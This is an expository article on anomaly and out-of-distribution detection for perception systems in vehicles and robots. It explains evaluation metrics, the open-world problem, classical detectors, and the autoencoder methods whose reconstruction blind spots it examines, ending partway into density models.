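# Anomaly detection without hand-made features and the open-world problem for deployed perception systems

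## What counts as an anomaly, a novelty and a distribution shift

Anomaly detection means finding observations that do not fit a set of data chosen as normal. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and factories use it to find failing bearings. In a perception system, the part of a vehicle, robot or plant that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, anomaly detection is also used to signal that the system has encountered something it was not prepared for.

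Perception systems need anomaly detection because of the way they learn. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) reports an explanation from Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University. The usual training method assumes that the world consists of, say, a thousand kinds of object, so a machine that meets a new kind will classify it as one of the thousand. This does no harm in a closed world, where the designers can list everything that will turn up. But a public road is an open world, where new categories, behaviours and hazards can appear at any time.

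### From a sensor stream to a single number

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) released driving data from cars that carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances to surrounding surfaces. *CrossLiDAR* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that each camera records 12 images a second and the lidar makes 20 sweeps a second, which together contain up to 1.4 million points. The six cameras therefore produce 72 images a second, and the lidar produces up to 4.2 million coordinates a second, three for each point.

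More recent equipment produces far more data. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a research car whose cameras record 72.5 million pixels per frame, or about 218 million numbers if each pixel has three colour values. At 12 frames a second, this would come to 2.6 billion numbers a second. Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars on the sixth-generation system for its driverless taxis, and Waymo (2026) gives the resolution of the new camera as 17 megapixels.

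Human labelling covers very little of this. In nuScenes, people drew boxes around objects in two frames from each second of recording and sorted the objects into 23 classes. The dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours of driving.

These numbers have to be summarized before an alarm can depend on them. Traditionally, an expert chooses a few quantities to compute, called hand-engineered features, such as the dominant frequency of a vibration signal. A feature-free detector instead works on the raw observations or on a representation, which is the vector of internal values that a trained network computes from an input. It is free only of hand-made features and still relies heavily on learned ones. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, considers it an important advantage of deep networks that they learn their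 own features, because plain distance between pixel values is useless for telling images apart. But a network learns only the features that its training task requires, and these may not separate a new kind of object from the nominal data, the observations that serve as the standard of normality.

The detector computes an anomaly score from the observation or its representation, where higher scores mean less normal. (Some authors reverse the sign, so that lower scores mean less normal.) If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the system takes an action its designers chose in advance. In Kumar's example, a car slows down and pulls over.

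Suppose that a detector gives 20 ordinary frames the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and gives five anomalous frames the scores 8.5, 16.5, 18.5, 25 and 30. Researchers usually report two figures for such a result:

- AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. There are 100 ways to pair an anomaly with an ordinary frame. The anomaly has the higher score in 8 + 16 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 82 of them, so the AUROC is 0.82. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.
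- FPR95 is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of the normal inputs. Here the threshold is 19, which accepts 19 of the 20 ordinary frames. Three of the five anomalies score below it, so the FPR95 is 60%.

In FPR95, "positive" means "accepted as normal", so a false positive is an anomaly that the detector missed, the opposite of a false alarm.

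At a threshold of 19, the detector in the example misses most of the anomalies, even though its AUROC is 0.82. AUROC summarizes performance over all possible thresholds, but a car has to run at one of them. The same threshold also raises a false alarm on one ordinary frame in twenty. For a camera at 12 frames a second, that is a false alarm about every two seconds, which is why false alarms per hour matter so much on sensor streams.

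### Changes of appearance and changes of category

P(x) is the distribution of inputs, or how often each kind of sensor reading occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability that the correct label is y given the reading x. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution when P(x) and P(y|x) both match the training data, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Under covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. The paper's example is a classifier trained on pictures of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the correct label is still "dog". Under semantic shift, P(y|x) changes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is given a picture of a fox.

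The second definition works best for look-alikes. A fox looks enough like the training dogs that the old label can be compared with the correct one. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the kangaroo as an example of a class that urban driving data lack. If nothing in the training data looks like a kangaroo, the training distribution has no P(y|x) at that point, and whether P(y|x) has "changed" is a matter of convention. The paper instead defines semantic shift through P(y), the frequencies of the labels. This definition covers the kangaroo, but read literally it also covers a summer with twice as many cyclists, when no category is new. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) treats changes in label frequency separately and reserves semantic shift for classes that the training data did not contain.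 This version is the easiest to apply, since it needs only the list of training classes.

How well do these definitions fit the road? Consider three cases.

When snow falls overnight on a street that the car has driven all summer, white frames go from rare to common, so P(x) changes, but a parked car under snow is still a parked car. This is standard covariate shift. The road surface fits that definition less well, because P(y|x) can change too. A smooth white patch beside the lane used to mean flat concrete, and now it may mean a kerb covered in snow. If the label is "drivable", the same pixels can therefore have a different correct answer.

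Next, a rider comes past on a OneWheel, a self-balancing electric board with a single wheel. Dietterich (2024) uses it as the example of a new object in *AI in Open Worlds*. If the system's classes are car, bicycle and pedestrian, the board fits none of them and the shift is semantic. But if the team's list includes "small personal vehicle", the board is an odd member of a known class, much like the car with a large bullbar that Li and colleagues describe as a familiar object with unfamiliar characteristics. Whether the board is a new category therefore depends partly on which labels the team chose.

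The third case is a traffic light, lit and upright, on the bed of a moving lorry. Every object in the scene is familiar, and "traffic light" is the correct name. If y is the object's name, this is at most a covariate shift, because the combination of objects is rare. If the input is only a small crop around the light, even P(x) may be unchanged. But the car has to determine whether the light governs its lane. If that is y, P(y|x) has changed, because the rule that a red light ahead means stop no longer holds. Which definition the scene meets therefore depends on the choice of x and y, which published definitions leave to whoever builds the system.

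A shift also differs from a novelty in that it is a property of a distribution. It is a change in how often things happen compared with the training data, so a single frame cannot show whether one has occurred. If a car moves from a city with few cyclists to one with many, the distribution has shifted even though each frame looks ordinary.

A novelty can be a single observation, and it can occur without a distribution shift. Suppose kangaroos have always appeared in one frame in ten million. The nuScenes dataset contains about 1.4 million camera images. If frames were drawn independently, a dataset of that size would have about an 87% chance of containing no kangaroos. Frames from the same drive resemble one another, so the real probability would be higher. If the training data contain no kangaroos, the first one the car encounters is new to the detector, even though the distribution has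 not changed.

Statistical tests on a batch of frames can detect the rise in cyclists. But a runtime monitor, a component that watches a system in operation and signals when the system's output should not be trusted, usually has to judge each frame as it arrives. Jaziri and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis test, on a single sample, of whether x came from the training distribution or from some other, unspecified distribution.

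Jaziri and colleagues' main complaint is that the kind of shift can't be identified from a single score. They ran several common detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave them altered photographs as well as images from unfamiliar datasets, including butterflies and handwritten digits. The detectors separated normal from abnormal inputs well, but the scores of the abnormal groups overlapped heavily, so using them to identify an image's group was much less successful. They also prove that if some probability moves from one set of inputs to another set with the same score, the distribution of inputs changes but the distribution of scores doesn't. Indistinguishable shifts therefore exist for nearly any single score, though the proof doesn't show that snow and OneWheels are such a pair. For real images, the evidence is the overlap in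 the experiment, which used small pictures rather than road scenes.

The difference matters because the right response depends on the cause, as Dietterich points out in Kumar's interview. Stopping may be sensible when an unidentified object crosses the car's path, but if the "object" is a blanket of snow on an icy day, the system has to allow for the ice and the driver behind.

### Rejecting the unknown and learning it

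Anomaly detection in the narrow sense requires no categories. The detector learns from nominal data and gives each input a score. A self-driving car also has to classify most of what it detects. This leads to the problem of open-set recognition, in which a system must classify inputs from known categories and reject inputs from unknown ones. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) first formally defined the problem.

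They begin from a weakness of ordinary classifiers. A linear classifier that separates dogs from birds and frogs does so with a flat boundary, and everything on the dog side counts as a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training data. Most of that side is open space, the region far from known examples, where there is no good basis for any label. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, let O be the open space, and let S be a large ball that contains both O and the training examples of the class. The open space risk is then

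$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_S f(x)\,dx}$$

or, in words, the share of the territory claimed for the class that lies far from any example of it.

For example, suppose there is a single measurement on a scale from 0 to 20, the training dogs lie at 4, 5 and 6, and "near" means within 1 of a training example. The supported region then runs from 3 to 7. A classifier that answers "dog" for everything above 3 covers a length of 17, of which 13 is open space, so its risk is 13/17, or about 0.76. A second cut-off at 8 reduces the length covered to 5, of which only 1 is open space, and the risk falls to 0.2. Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine does much the same thing in many dimensions by adding a second plane to the first.

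A classifier can achieve low open space risk simply by accepting almost nothing. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising the sum of open space risk and a weighted measure of the errors on training data. In *Towards Open World Recognition* (2015), Bendale and Boult prove that for a certain family of classifiers, some threshold brings open space risk to zero, but they warn that at this threshold the classifier may recognise few or no new examples of the classes it knows.

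Scheirer and colleagues also measure how open a problem is:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

where the target classes are those that the system must identify. With 23 classes in all three places the openness is 0. If the test contains 230 classes and the other two numbers stay at 23, it rises to about 57%. The measure suits benchmarks, where someone has counted the test classes. Nobody can do this for a road, and Scheirer and colleagues themselves expect openness to approach 100% in almost any unconstrained setting.

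The risk formula does not define "far" when x is an image. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) argues for measuring distance in a network's feature space rather than between pixels, which makes the guarantee depend on what the network has learned to represent. The same paper rejects classifier uncertainty as the test for unknown inputs. A classifier normally converts its raw class scores into probabilities that sum to 1 over the known classes. If an unfamiliar object produces raw scores of 4, 0 and 0 in a three-class system, the first class receives a probability of about 96%. Scores of 12, 8 and 8 give the same probability, because the conversion depends only on the differences between scores. An object that faintly resembles a van, and resembles no other known class, can therefore be classified as a van with high confidence. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), a survey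 of the field, states that "uncertain is not unknown" and adds that unknown inputs need not produce uncertain predictions.

Open-world recognition also requires the system to learn the new category. In Bendale and Boult's definition, a recognition function with a novelty detector first assigns each input either a known class or the label 0, for unknown. A labelling process then names the classes of the inputs labelled 0. Finally, an incremental learning procedure adds the new classes to the classifier, ideally without retraining it from scratch, and must keep the open space risk of each new class under control. Bendale and Boult would like all three steps to be automatic but assume that people do the labelling. A OneWheel would first be labelled 0 and later become, say, class 24. The definition does not cover how the car should act when it first encounters the board, while it is still an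 unknown.

### Novel categories and novel hazards

The idea of an open world covers more than the unknown classes discussed so far. In his presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, *Artificial Intelligence in the Open World*, Horvitz (2008) spoke of an inescapable incompleteness in sensing, reasoning and representation. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, describe sudden novel changes that fall outside the scope of the training data, and these need not involve a new class of object.

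Dietterich, crediting Horvitz's address, draws four nested spaces. The innermost is the task, the space of problems the system must handle. The modelled universe surrounds it and contains whatever the system's categories and features can represent. The known universe is larger and contains everything the designers know of. The possible universe contains the other three and presumably has no bounds.

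For a driving system built in Europe, kangaroos belong to the known universe but perhaps not to the modelled one. Its engineers know that kangaroos exist and could add them to the label list. The OneWheel belonged only to the possible universe before it was invented, so engineers could not have listed it.

In a narrow system, the modelled universe covers only the task. Dietterich's example is a classifier of freshwater insects, which biologists use to judge the health of streams. Entomologists collected about 100 specimens from each of 54 groups, and the classifier reached an accuracy of around 90%. But the United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insect, and field samples also contain leaves and rubbish. Dietterich's team estimated an equal error rate of 20%, which means that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the system accepted a fifth of the novel specimens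 and rejected a fifth of the known ones. He concluded that the classifier was unusable until someone dealt with the novel classes. In his view, foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, expand the modelled universe to nearly match the known one, although what they have learned may be unreliable. The possible universe still lies outside the modelled one.

Safety engineering also tends to assume a closed world. Designers first define the task and the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which an automated system is meant to work. They then list the known hazards (regions of states likely to lead to harm), put a safety margin around each, and design a controller that keeps the system outside these margins.

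The ODD, which people write down, is easily confused with the training distribution, which is whatever produced the data. A system's ODD may include snow even though its training data contain hardly any, and a kangaroo can hop onto a road that is within the ODD. Dietterich notes that the common practice of gathering data from as many sources as possible does not guarantee good coverage of the operational domain.

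Dietterich therefore names two challenges of open worlds, novel categories and novel hazards. A novel hazard is a route to harm that the designers did not list, whether or not it involves a new object. The traffic light on the lorry could be one. A flat tyre or a loss of power steering could also be one if the designers had not planned for it, because it changes how the car responds to its controls but not what the cameras see. The two challenges overlap because a new object may create a hazard. In his later talk, Dietterich lists novel objects among the perception failures that lead to novel hazards, along with novel imaging conditions and insufficient sensors.

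His most instructive case contains nothing unfamiliar. A car must keep at least two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, and the logged distance never falls below two metres, so the car has followed its rule. To recognise the near miss, the system would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put, and an anomaly score for each camera frame does not contain that information. It may take an accident investigation or a recall for anyone to describe such a hazard.

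## How detectors learn what is normal from raw observations

A detector without hand-engineered features still needs a rule that turns nominal data into anomaly scores. Several of the common rules now in use predate deep learning, and engineers first applied them to hand-engineered features. Each rule relies on an assumption about how anomalies differ from nominal data, and designers must still make choices that serve part of the purpose hand-engineered features did.

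### Distances, random cuts and boundaries

The simplest detector stores the nominal data and measures how far a new observation x lies from them. If x₍₁₎ to x₍ₖ₎ are the k stored observations nearest to x, the score is

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x - x_{(i)}\rVert$$

Nearest-neighbor detectors assume that anomalies lie far from all nominal data, but what counts as far can vary from region to region. Suppose a vibration sensor reads 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 while a machine idles, and 10, 12, 14 and 16 while it works under load. With k = 1, a new reading's score is its distance to the nearest of these, so 2.1 scores 0.8 and 17.5 scores 1.5. The higher score goes to 17.5, which is unremarkable because readings under load are normally 2 apart, even though 2.1 is well outside the tight idling range.

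The local outlier factor corrects for this. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, gives a simplified version that divides the distance from x to its kth nearest neighbour by the average distance from x's k nearest neighbours to their own kth nearest neighbours. Under this rule, an anomaly is a point that lies in a sparser area than its neighbours do. The reading of 2.1 now scores 0.8/0.1 = 8, and the reading of 17.5 scores 1.5/2 = 0.75.

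For both methods, people choose k, the distance measure and the scale of each input. Dietterich points out that a feature that appears twice counts twice in the distance. A machine with two thermometers and one microphone would therefore give heat twice the weight of sound. The choice of k matters when the training data contain anomalies. With k = 1, a single recording of a fault among the nominal data is enough to make the next occurrence of that fault look normal.

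An isolation forest uses random cuts instead of an explicit distance. The algorithm picks one input at random, picks a cut-off at random between that input's lowest and highest values, splits the data there, and repeats until every observation is alone. It builds about 100 such trees. An odd observation tends to end up alone after few cuts, so the score is

$$A(x) = 2^{-\bar{d}(x)/r}$$

where d̄(x) is the average number of cuts and r is the number to expect. If r is 10, an observation that takes 10 cuts to isolate scores 0.5 and one that takes 2 cuts scores 0.87. The method assumes that anomalies are rare and stand out on a few individual inputs. That is reasonable for a table of temperatures and pressures, but the brightness of one pixel says almost nothing about a road scene. The main human choice is therefore what the inputs are.

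One-class methods draw a boundary around the nominal data. The one-class support vector machine computes

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x, x_i) - \rho, \qquad A(x) = -f(x)$$

where the kernel k is a measure of similarity, typically close to 1 for near-identical observations and close to 0 for distant ones. The weights α pick out a subset of the training data, and ρ sets the boundary. Support vector data description, or SVDD, instead looks for the smallest sphere that contains most of the nominal data. Both methods assume that anomalies fall outside a region that the chosen kernel can enclose tightly. Designers choose the kernel, its width, and the share of the training data that may fall outside.

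Dietterich reports a comparison by Andrew Emmott and colleagues, who ran eight detectors on 11,888 test sets derived from 19 public data collections. Nearest neighbours and isolation forests did best, and the two kernel methods did worst. All eight detectors worked on ready-made features, so the ranking may not hold for raw sensor data.

Deep SVDD replaces the kernel with a neural network f and trains it to send all nominal observations close to a fixed point c. The anomaly score of an observation x is the distance ‖f(x) − c‖. Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller (2025) point out in *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* that a network sending every input to c has no training error but detects nothing. When each layer adds a learnable shift to a weighted sum of its inputs, setting the weights to zero and the last shift to c produces such a network. Deep SVDD therefore removes the shifts, which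 also limits the patterns the network can learn.

DEAN trains many small networks to output 1 for nominal data and removes the shift only from the last layer. Its anomaly score is the average of the networks' deviations from their usual output. A network that outputs 1 for everything adds nothing to that average, so the other networks still determine the score. On 121 benchmark datasets, DEAN came close to the best of 19 competing methods.

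Klüttermann and colleagues also give a formula that covers a whole group of detectors:

$$A(x) = \lVert f(x) - g(x)\rVert$$

Here g is a target that the network f learns to match on nominal data. In Deep SVDD, g(x) is the constant c, and in an autoencoder it is x itself. Training makes the difference between f(x) and g(x) small for nominal data but does nothing to make it large for anomalies. This limitation matters most for autoencoders.

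### Reconstruction error and Pomerleau's van

An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses the input into a short code, and a decoder D, which rebuilds the input from the code. The usual score is the squared error of the rebuild:

$$A(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x))\rVert^2$$

A network with a narrow bottleneck, trained only on normal data, is assumed to learn to compress those data but to compress anything else badly.

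Dean Pomerleau used this idea at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s to judge when a self-driving van could trust its steering. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) had already trained a small network to follow roads using images from a camera and a laser range finder. A later version took a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers, and had 30 outputs for steering directions. In his lecture on the system, *ALVINN*, Alex Waibel gives the number of weights as 961 × 4 + 5 × 30, which implies only four hidden units between the image and the steering outputs.

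Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, added a second set of 960 outputs to the network and trained it both to steer as a person had and to reproduce its input image. Training typically took about three minutes, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile and the camera recorded several hundred images. The few hidden units came to encode what those images had in common, such as the position of road edges and lane markings, and had no capacity left for the details of an unfamiliar scene.

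Pomerleau did not use squared error. He computed the correlation ρ between the input image I and the rebuilt image R,

$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar{I}\,\bar{R}}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}$$

and took 1 − ρ as the reconstruction error. Correlation ignores overall brightness and contrast, which sometimes differed between the two images even on familiar roads. This was a human judgement about what should not count as abnormal. A detector with this score will not react if the rebuilt image is merely a darker copy of the input.

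The network, trained only on single-lane paths, was tested on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path and ended as a two-lane street. Its reconstruction error had a correlation of 0.92 with its steering error, measured against a person's steering. At a fork and on the two-lane section, the network reconstructed the image poorly and steered incorrectly.

The van used the score to set its speed, driving faster when the network rebuilt the image well. When the map showed an intersection ahead, a sudden rise in the error confirmed that the van had reached it. The system also ran several networks side by side, each trained on a different type of road, and steered with the one that rebuilt the image best. It drove this way on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles an hour. Pomerleau published the method again in a journal article, *Reliability Estimation for Neural Network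 Based Autonomous Driving* (1994).

The evidence comes from one short drive on two kinds of road, and Pomerleau attributes the success to the small number of hidden units and the narrow range of training. Unlike many later detectors, his network used the same hidden units to produce the steering and the rebuilt image, so a poorly rebuilt image was direct evidence that the steering had a poor basis. When a separate autoencoder monitors a driving network, a poorly rebuilt image shows that the input is unusual, but the driving network may still handle it correctly. Pomerleau considered using separate hidden units for the two outputs but left open whether the score would still predict steering errors.

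Dietterich sums up the principle as "anomaly detection through failure", which means choosing a task at which the system should fail when the input is abnormal. The task can be as simple as reconstructing the input. On Mars, the ChemCam instrument fires a laser at rocks up to seven metres away and records 6,144 spectral bands. Dietterich describes a program called DEMUD that fits a linear autoencoder to the spectra a scientist has marked as uninteresting, then shows the scientist the spectrum it reconstructs worst. *Finding Outliers in a Haystack* (2025) applies reconstruction to large scenes of laser points. It trains an autoencoder to learn the scenes' "default context", and the autoencoder should then reconstruct objects that do not belong less accurately.

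### A window from three sensors

Suppose three sensors measure a vehicle's speed in metres per second, and a window holds two readings from each, taken one second apart. The window is then a list of six numbers. In normal driving the sensors agree apart from a little noise, so the six numbers mostly depend on just two quantities, the speed at the first moment and the speed at the second.

A linear autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck can store the average of the three sensor readings at each moment. The decoder then uses each average as its reconstruction of all three readings. Training on squared error leads to this solution, or to an equivalent pair of numbers, as long as the speed varies more than the noise.

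| | Sensor A | Sensor B | Sensor C | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal window | 10.1, 12.0 | 9.9, 12.1 | 10.0, 11.9 | |
| Rebuilt | 10.0, 12.0 | 10.0, 12.0 | 10.0, 12.0 | |
| Residual | 0.1, 0.0 | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.0, −0.1 | 0.04 |
| Faulty window | 10.1, 13.0 | 9.9, 13.0 | 10.0, 10.0 | |
| Rebuilt | 10.0, 12.0 | 10.0, 12.0 | 10.0, 12.0 | |
| Residual | 0.1, 1.0 | −0.1, 1.0 | 0.0, −2.0 | 6.02 |

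In the faulty window, sensor C is stuck at 10.0 while the vehicle speeds up. The error is about 150 times that of the normal window, so almost any sensible threshold separates them. The two windows have the same code, (10.0, 12.0), so the fault shows up only in the residual. The residual is worse at locating the fault than at detecting it. Sensor C has the largest error, but the two healthy sensors each show an error of 1.0 because the stuck reading has pulled the average down.

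Some of the choices people made, including the size of the bottleneck, have much the same effect as designing a feature for disagreement between the sensors by hand. With a six-number bottleneck, the autoencoder could copy every window perfectly and would detect nothing. With only one number, it could store little more than the overall average, 11.0, and the normal window would score 6.04, about the same as the stuck sensor scored with a two-number bottleneck.

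The scaling of the channels also affects the score. If sensor C recorded kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, an error of the same physical size would count about 13 times as much (3.6 squared). Dividing each channel by its usual spread avoids this, but it also magnifies channels that hardly vary, so trivial noise in them can dominate the score.

Suppose all three sensors' readings jump from 10 to 40 metres per second within one second because the sensors share a faulty clock. No road vehicle can accelerate that fast. But the sensors agree, the two averages are 10 and 40, and the decoder rebuilds the window perfectly. The score is 0, which is lower than the normal window's score.

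### Why autoencoders rebuild anomalies

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that linear autoencoders have this weakness in general. Let the columns of V be the directions that the bottleneck keeps, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The autoencoder rebuilds a centred observation a, written as a row of numbers, as aVVᵀ. If a is any combination of the kept directions, a = cVᵀ, then

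$$aVV^\top = cV^\top V V^\top = cV^\top = a$$

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The error is zero however large c is, so some perfectly rebuilt points lie as far from the training data as one likes. In the example, these are all the windows in which the three sensors agree.

Many modern networks are linear in pieces because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Bouman and Heskes argue that beyond the edge of the training data there can be regions where no units switch on or off. In such a region the network is a single linear map and can keep reconstructing inputs accurately far from the training data. They found such regions when they trained small ReLU networks on two-dimensional data. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, extrapolated less, but when the nominal data formed two separate clusters, they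 had low reconstruction error in a strip between the clusters.

One study trained an autoencoder with a two-number bottleneck on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, then searched the space of codes for inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed with low error. One code produced a shape that resembled none of the three digits. The shape's reconstruction loss was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training image. An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s gave a similar result with a blend of the two digits.

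The decoder produced these shapes, so the experiment shows that blind spots exist but not how often camera images would fall into one. The effect also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting values, and it sometimes disappeared in one round of training and returned in the next. Bouman and Heskes therefore warn that an autoencoder can appear to work well even though its users cannot tell from nominal data alone whether it will fail on future inputs.

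A detector can also miss anomalies that fall between familiar situations. Suppose a robot arm moves either its shoulder or its elbow, but never both at once. On a graph with one axis for each joint's movement, the normal positions form two lines that cross at the origin. A linear autoencoder that rebuilds both lines must also rebuild the whole plane, including positions where both joints move. A linear autoencoder with only one number in its bottleneck rebuilds at least one of the normal movements badly.

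Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, describe these as two opposite failures. "Join blindness" means the network can rebuild too much, including combinations of normal patterns that never occur. "Meet preference" means it keeps what the normal patterns share and loses what is specific to each. A narrower bottleneck is not always safer, since they found that widening it from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC on the same three digits from 0.866 to 0.893.

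The CMS Collaboration (2025) reached a similar conclusion with simulated particle collisions in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*. It trained an autoencoder on particle sprays from known processes and tested it on sprays that would contain dark matter. The autoencoder detected these better earlier in training than when it rebuilt its nominal data best, at which point its AUROC was close to 0.5, no better than chance. Shrinking the bottleneck from six numbers to five, four, three or two made no real difference. The input was only eight quantities that physicists had chosen by hand, so this failure does not require thousands of raw dimensions.

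Anomalies that are simpler than the nominal data cause a further problem. Yamaç and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which forces its codes to follow a simple probability distribution, on sharp, high-quality images. It rebuilt smooth shapes well but fine detail badly. Under the strongest blur, the quality of its rebuilds rose from 27.6 to 37.0 decibels, which corresponds to roughly a ninth of the squared error. Over seven blur tests, its AUROC was 0.133, so it usually scored the blurred image as more normal than the sharp one. A vehicle with such a detector might be less likely to raise an alarm when its lens fogged up.

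### Remedies for the rebuilding problem

Some remedies keep the autoencoder and add a check on the code. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) describes DAGMM, which combines the code with measures of reconstruction error and fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the result. An observation that the network reconstructs well can still get a high anomaly score if its code lies in a sparse region. This would catch the jump from 10 to 40 metres per second, because the code (10, 40) is far from any normal code. But Bouman and Heskes found that some constructed anomalies had codes among or near those of normal data, and concluded that distance or density in the code space doesn't always help.

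Other designers restrict what the decoder can produce. One method stores prototypes of normal data and rebuilds each input from them. According to Bouman and Heskes, this limits the rebuilding of anomalies far from the normal data but also makes the network much worse at rebuilding in general. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes restoration methods, which "heal" an image by moving it towards the normal distribution and then compare the healed image with the original. Diffusion models similarly reconstruct an input by gradually removing noise.

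The normalized autoencoder tackles the cause more directly. It treats the reconstruction error E(x) as an energy and defines a probability from it:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{e^{-E_\theta(x)}}{\int e^{-E_\theta(u)}\,du}$$

Inputs that the network rebuilds well have high probability. Because the total has to be 1, the network cannot give high probability to everything. During training, a random walk looks for inputs with a low error, and the loss compares their error with that of the nominal data:

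$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{nominal}}[E(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{walk}}[E(x)]$$

Minimising L lowers the error on the nominal data and raises it on anything else the walk has found that the network rebuilds well. In the CMS Collaboration's experiments, this training was unstable, and both errors eventually grew without limit. A modified loss stopped this growth, but after long training the network again began to rebuild anomalies. The collaboration therefore replaced the loss with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points from the walk would have to move to match the nominal data.

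The new version trained stably and separated the dark-matter sprays well. It worked even when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it did not need a bottleneck. Training could take up to ten times as long, but scoring a new input took no longer. However, a random walk through eight dimensions is a modest test compared with one through the pixels of a camera image.

Yamaç and colleagues take a different approach, which they call push and pull. They add a disturbance to a nominal input s to get s̃, feed s̃ to the network, and call the result ŝ. The loss is

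$$L = d(\hat{s}, s) + \max\{0,\ \alpha\,d(\tilde{s}, s) - d(\hat{s}, \tilde{s})\}$$

The first term pulls the output towards the clean input, and the second pushes it away from the disturbed input by a margin that grows with the disturbance. A second autoencoder inside the first can repeat the procedure on the codes.

On the three digits, push and pull alone raised the AUROC only from 0.893 to 0.897. Adding the second autoencoder, random masking of the input and a penalty that encourages sparse codes raised it to 0.929. The gains were much larger on degraded photographs. For rain, the AUROC rose from 0.44 with a plain autoencoder to 0.96 with the nested version, and for blur from 0.57 to 0.90. The training disturbances included artificial blur but not rain, so the blur result partly tests a condition the designers had anticipated.

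The guarantee covers only the kinds of disturbance sampled during training. Rain is also often only a covariate shift, so a detector that reliably reports it may be what a camera engineer wants but a nuisance to someone looking for unknown objects.

Dietterich remains sceptical of deep autoencoders. Designers have to limit the capacity of both the bottleneck and the decoder, or the network becomes a general-purpose image compressor, and he thinks very few people can get this to work.

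### Forecasts over a time window

A sensor stream offers another task at which a detector can fail: predicting the next reading from the last p readings. The score is the forecasting error

$$A_t = \lVert x_t - f(x_{t-p}, \dots, x_{t-1})\rVert^2$$

The method assumes that normal behaviour is predictable and that an anomaly breaks the pattern. Given speeds of 8 and 10 metres per second, a forecaster might predict 12. If all three sensors then read 40, each has an error of 28, and the detector catches the fault that the linear autoencoder missed. However, the detector can miss slow drift. If a sensor's readings gain a hundredth of a unit each second, every forecast from recent readings can closely match the next one while the readings move far from the true value.

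Window length limits which patterns the detector can learn. A half-second window is too short to show the rhythm of a damaged gear tooth that strikes once every two seconds. A much longer window gives the model more inputs to fit, and a brief fault may take up only a small part of it. Someone also has to choose the sampling rate, how far ahead to predict, and which channels to predict together. These choices reflect knowledge of the machine, as the choice of a dominant frequency did.

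Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection for Multi-Sensor Time-Series Signals*, combine forecasting with reconstruction. They arrange each window of data as a matrix with one row per signal and one column per moment, and compress it with a convolutional autoencoder. A second network predicts the next codes from the current codes and the reconstruction errors. The final score adds the reconstruction and prediction errors. They combine the two methods because a forecaster can learn to store only the last few values, while an autoencoder can store what it has memorised about its inputs. The weight that balances the two errors is also a human choice.

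Forecasting error is also high when something is normal but hard to predict, such as a pedestrian who turns round. One alternative is to train M forecasters on different random samples of the nominal data and measure how much they disagree. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, includes a detector of this kind. If x̂⁽ᵐ⁾ is the forecast of model m and x̄ is the average forecast, a simple version of the score is

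$$A_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert \hat{x}^{(m)}_{t+1} - \bar{x}_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The score is available before the next reading arrives. It depends on models trained on similar data agreeing where those data were plentiful and disagreeing where they were sparse. But the models can agree on a wrong forecast if they all extrapolate in the same way.

### Probability densities and normalizing flows

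A density model estimates how probable each observation is under the nominal distribution and uses the surprise as the score:

$$A(x) = -\log p(x)$$

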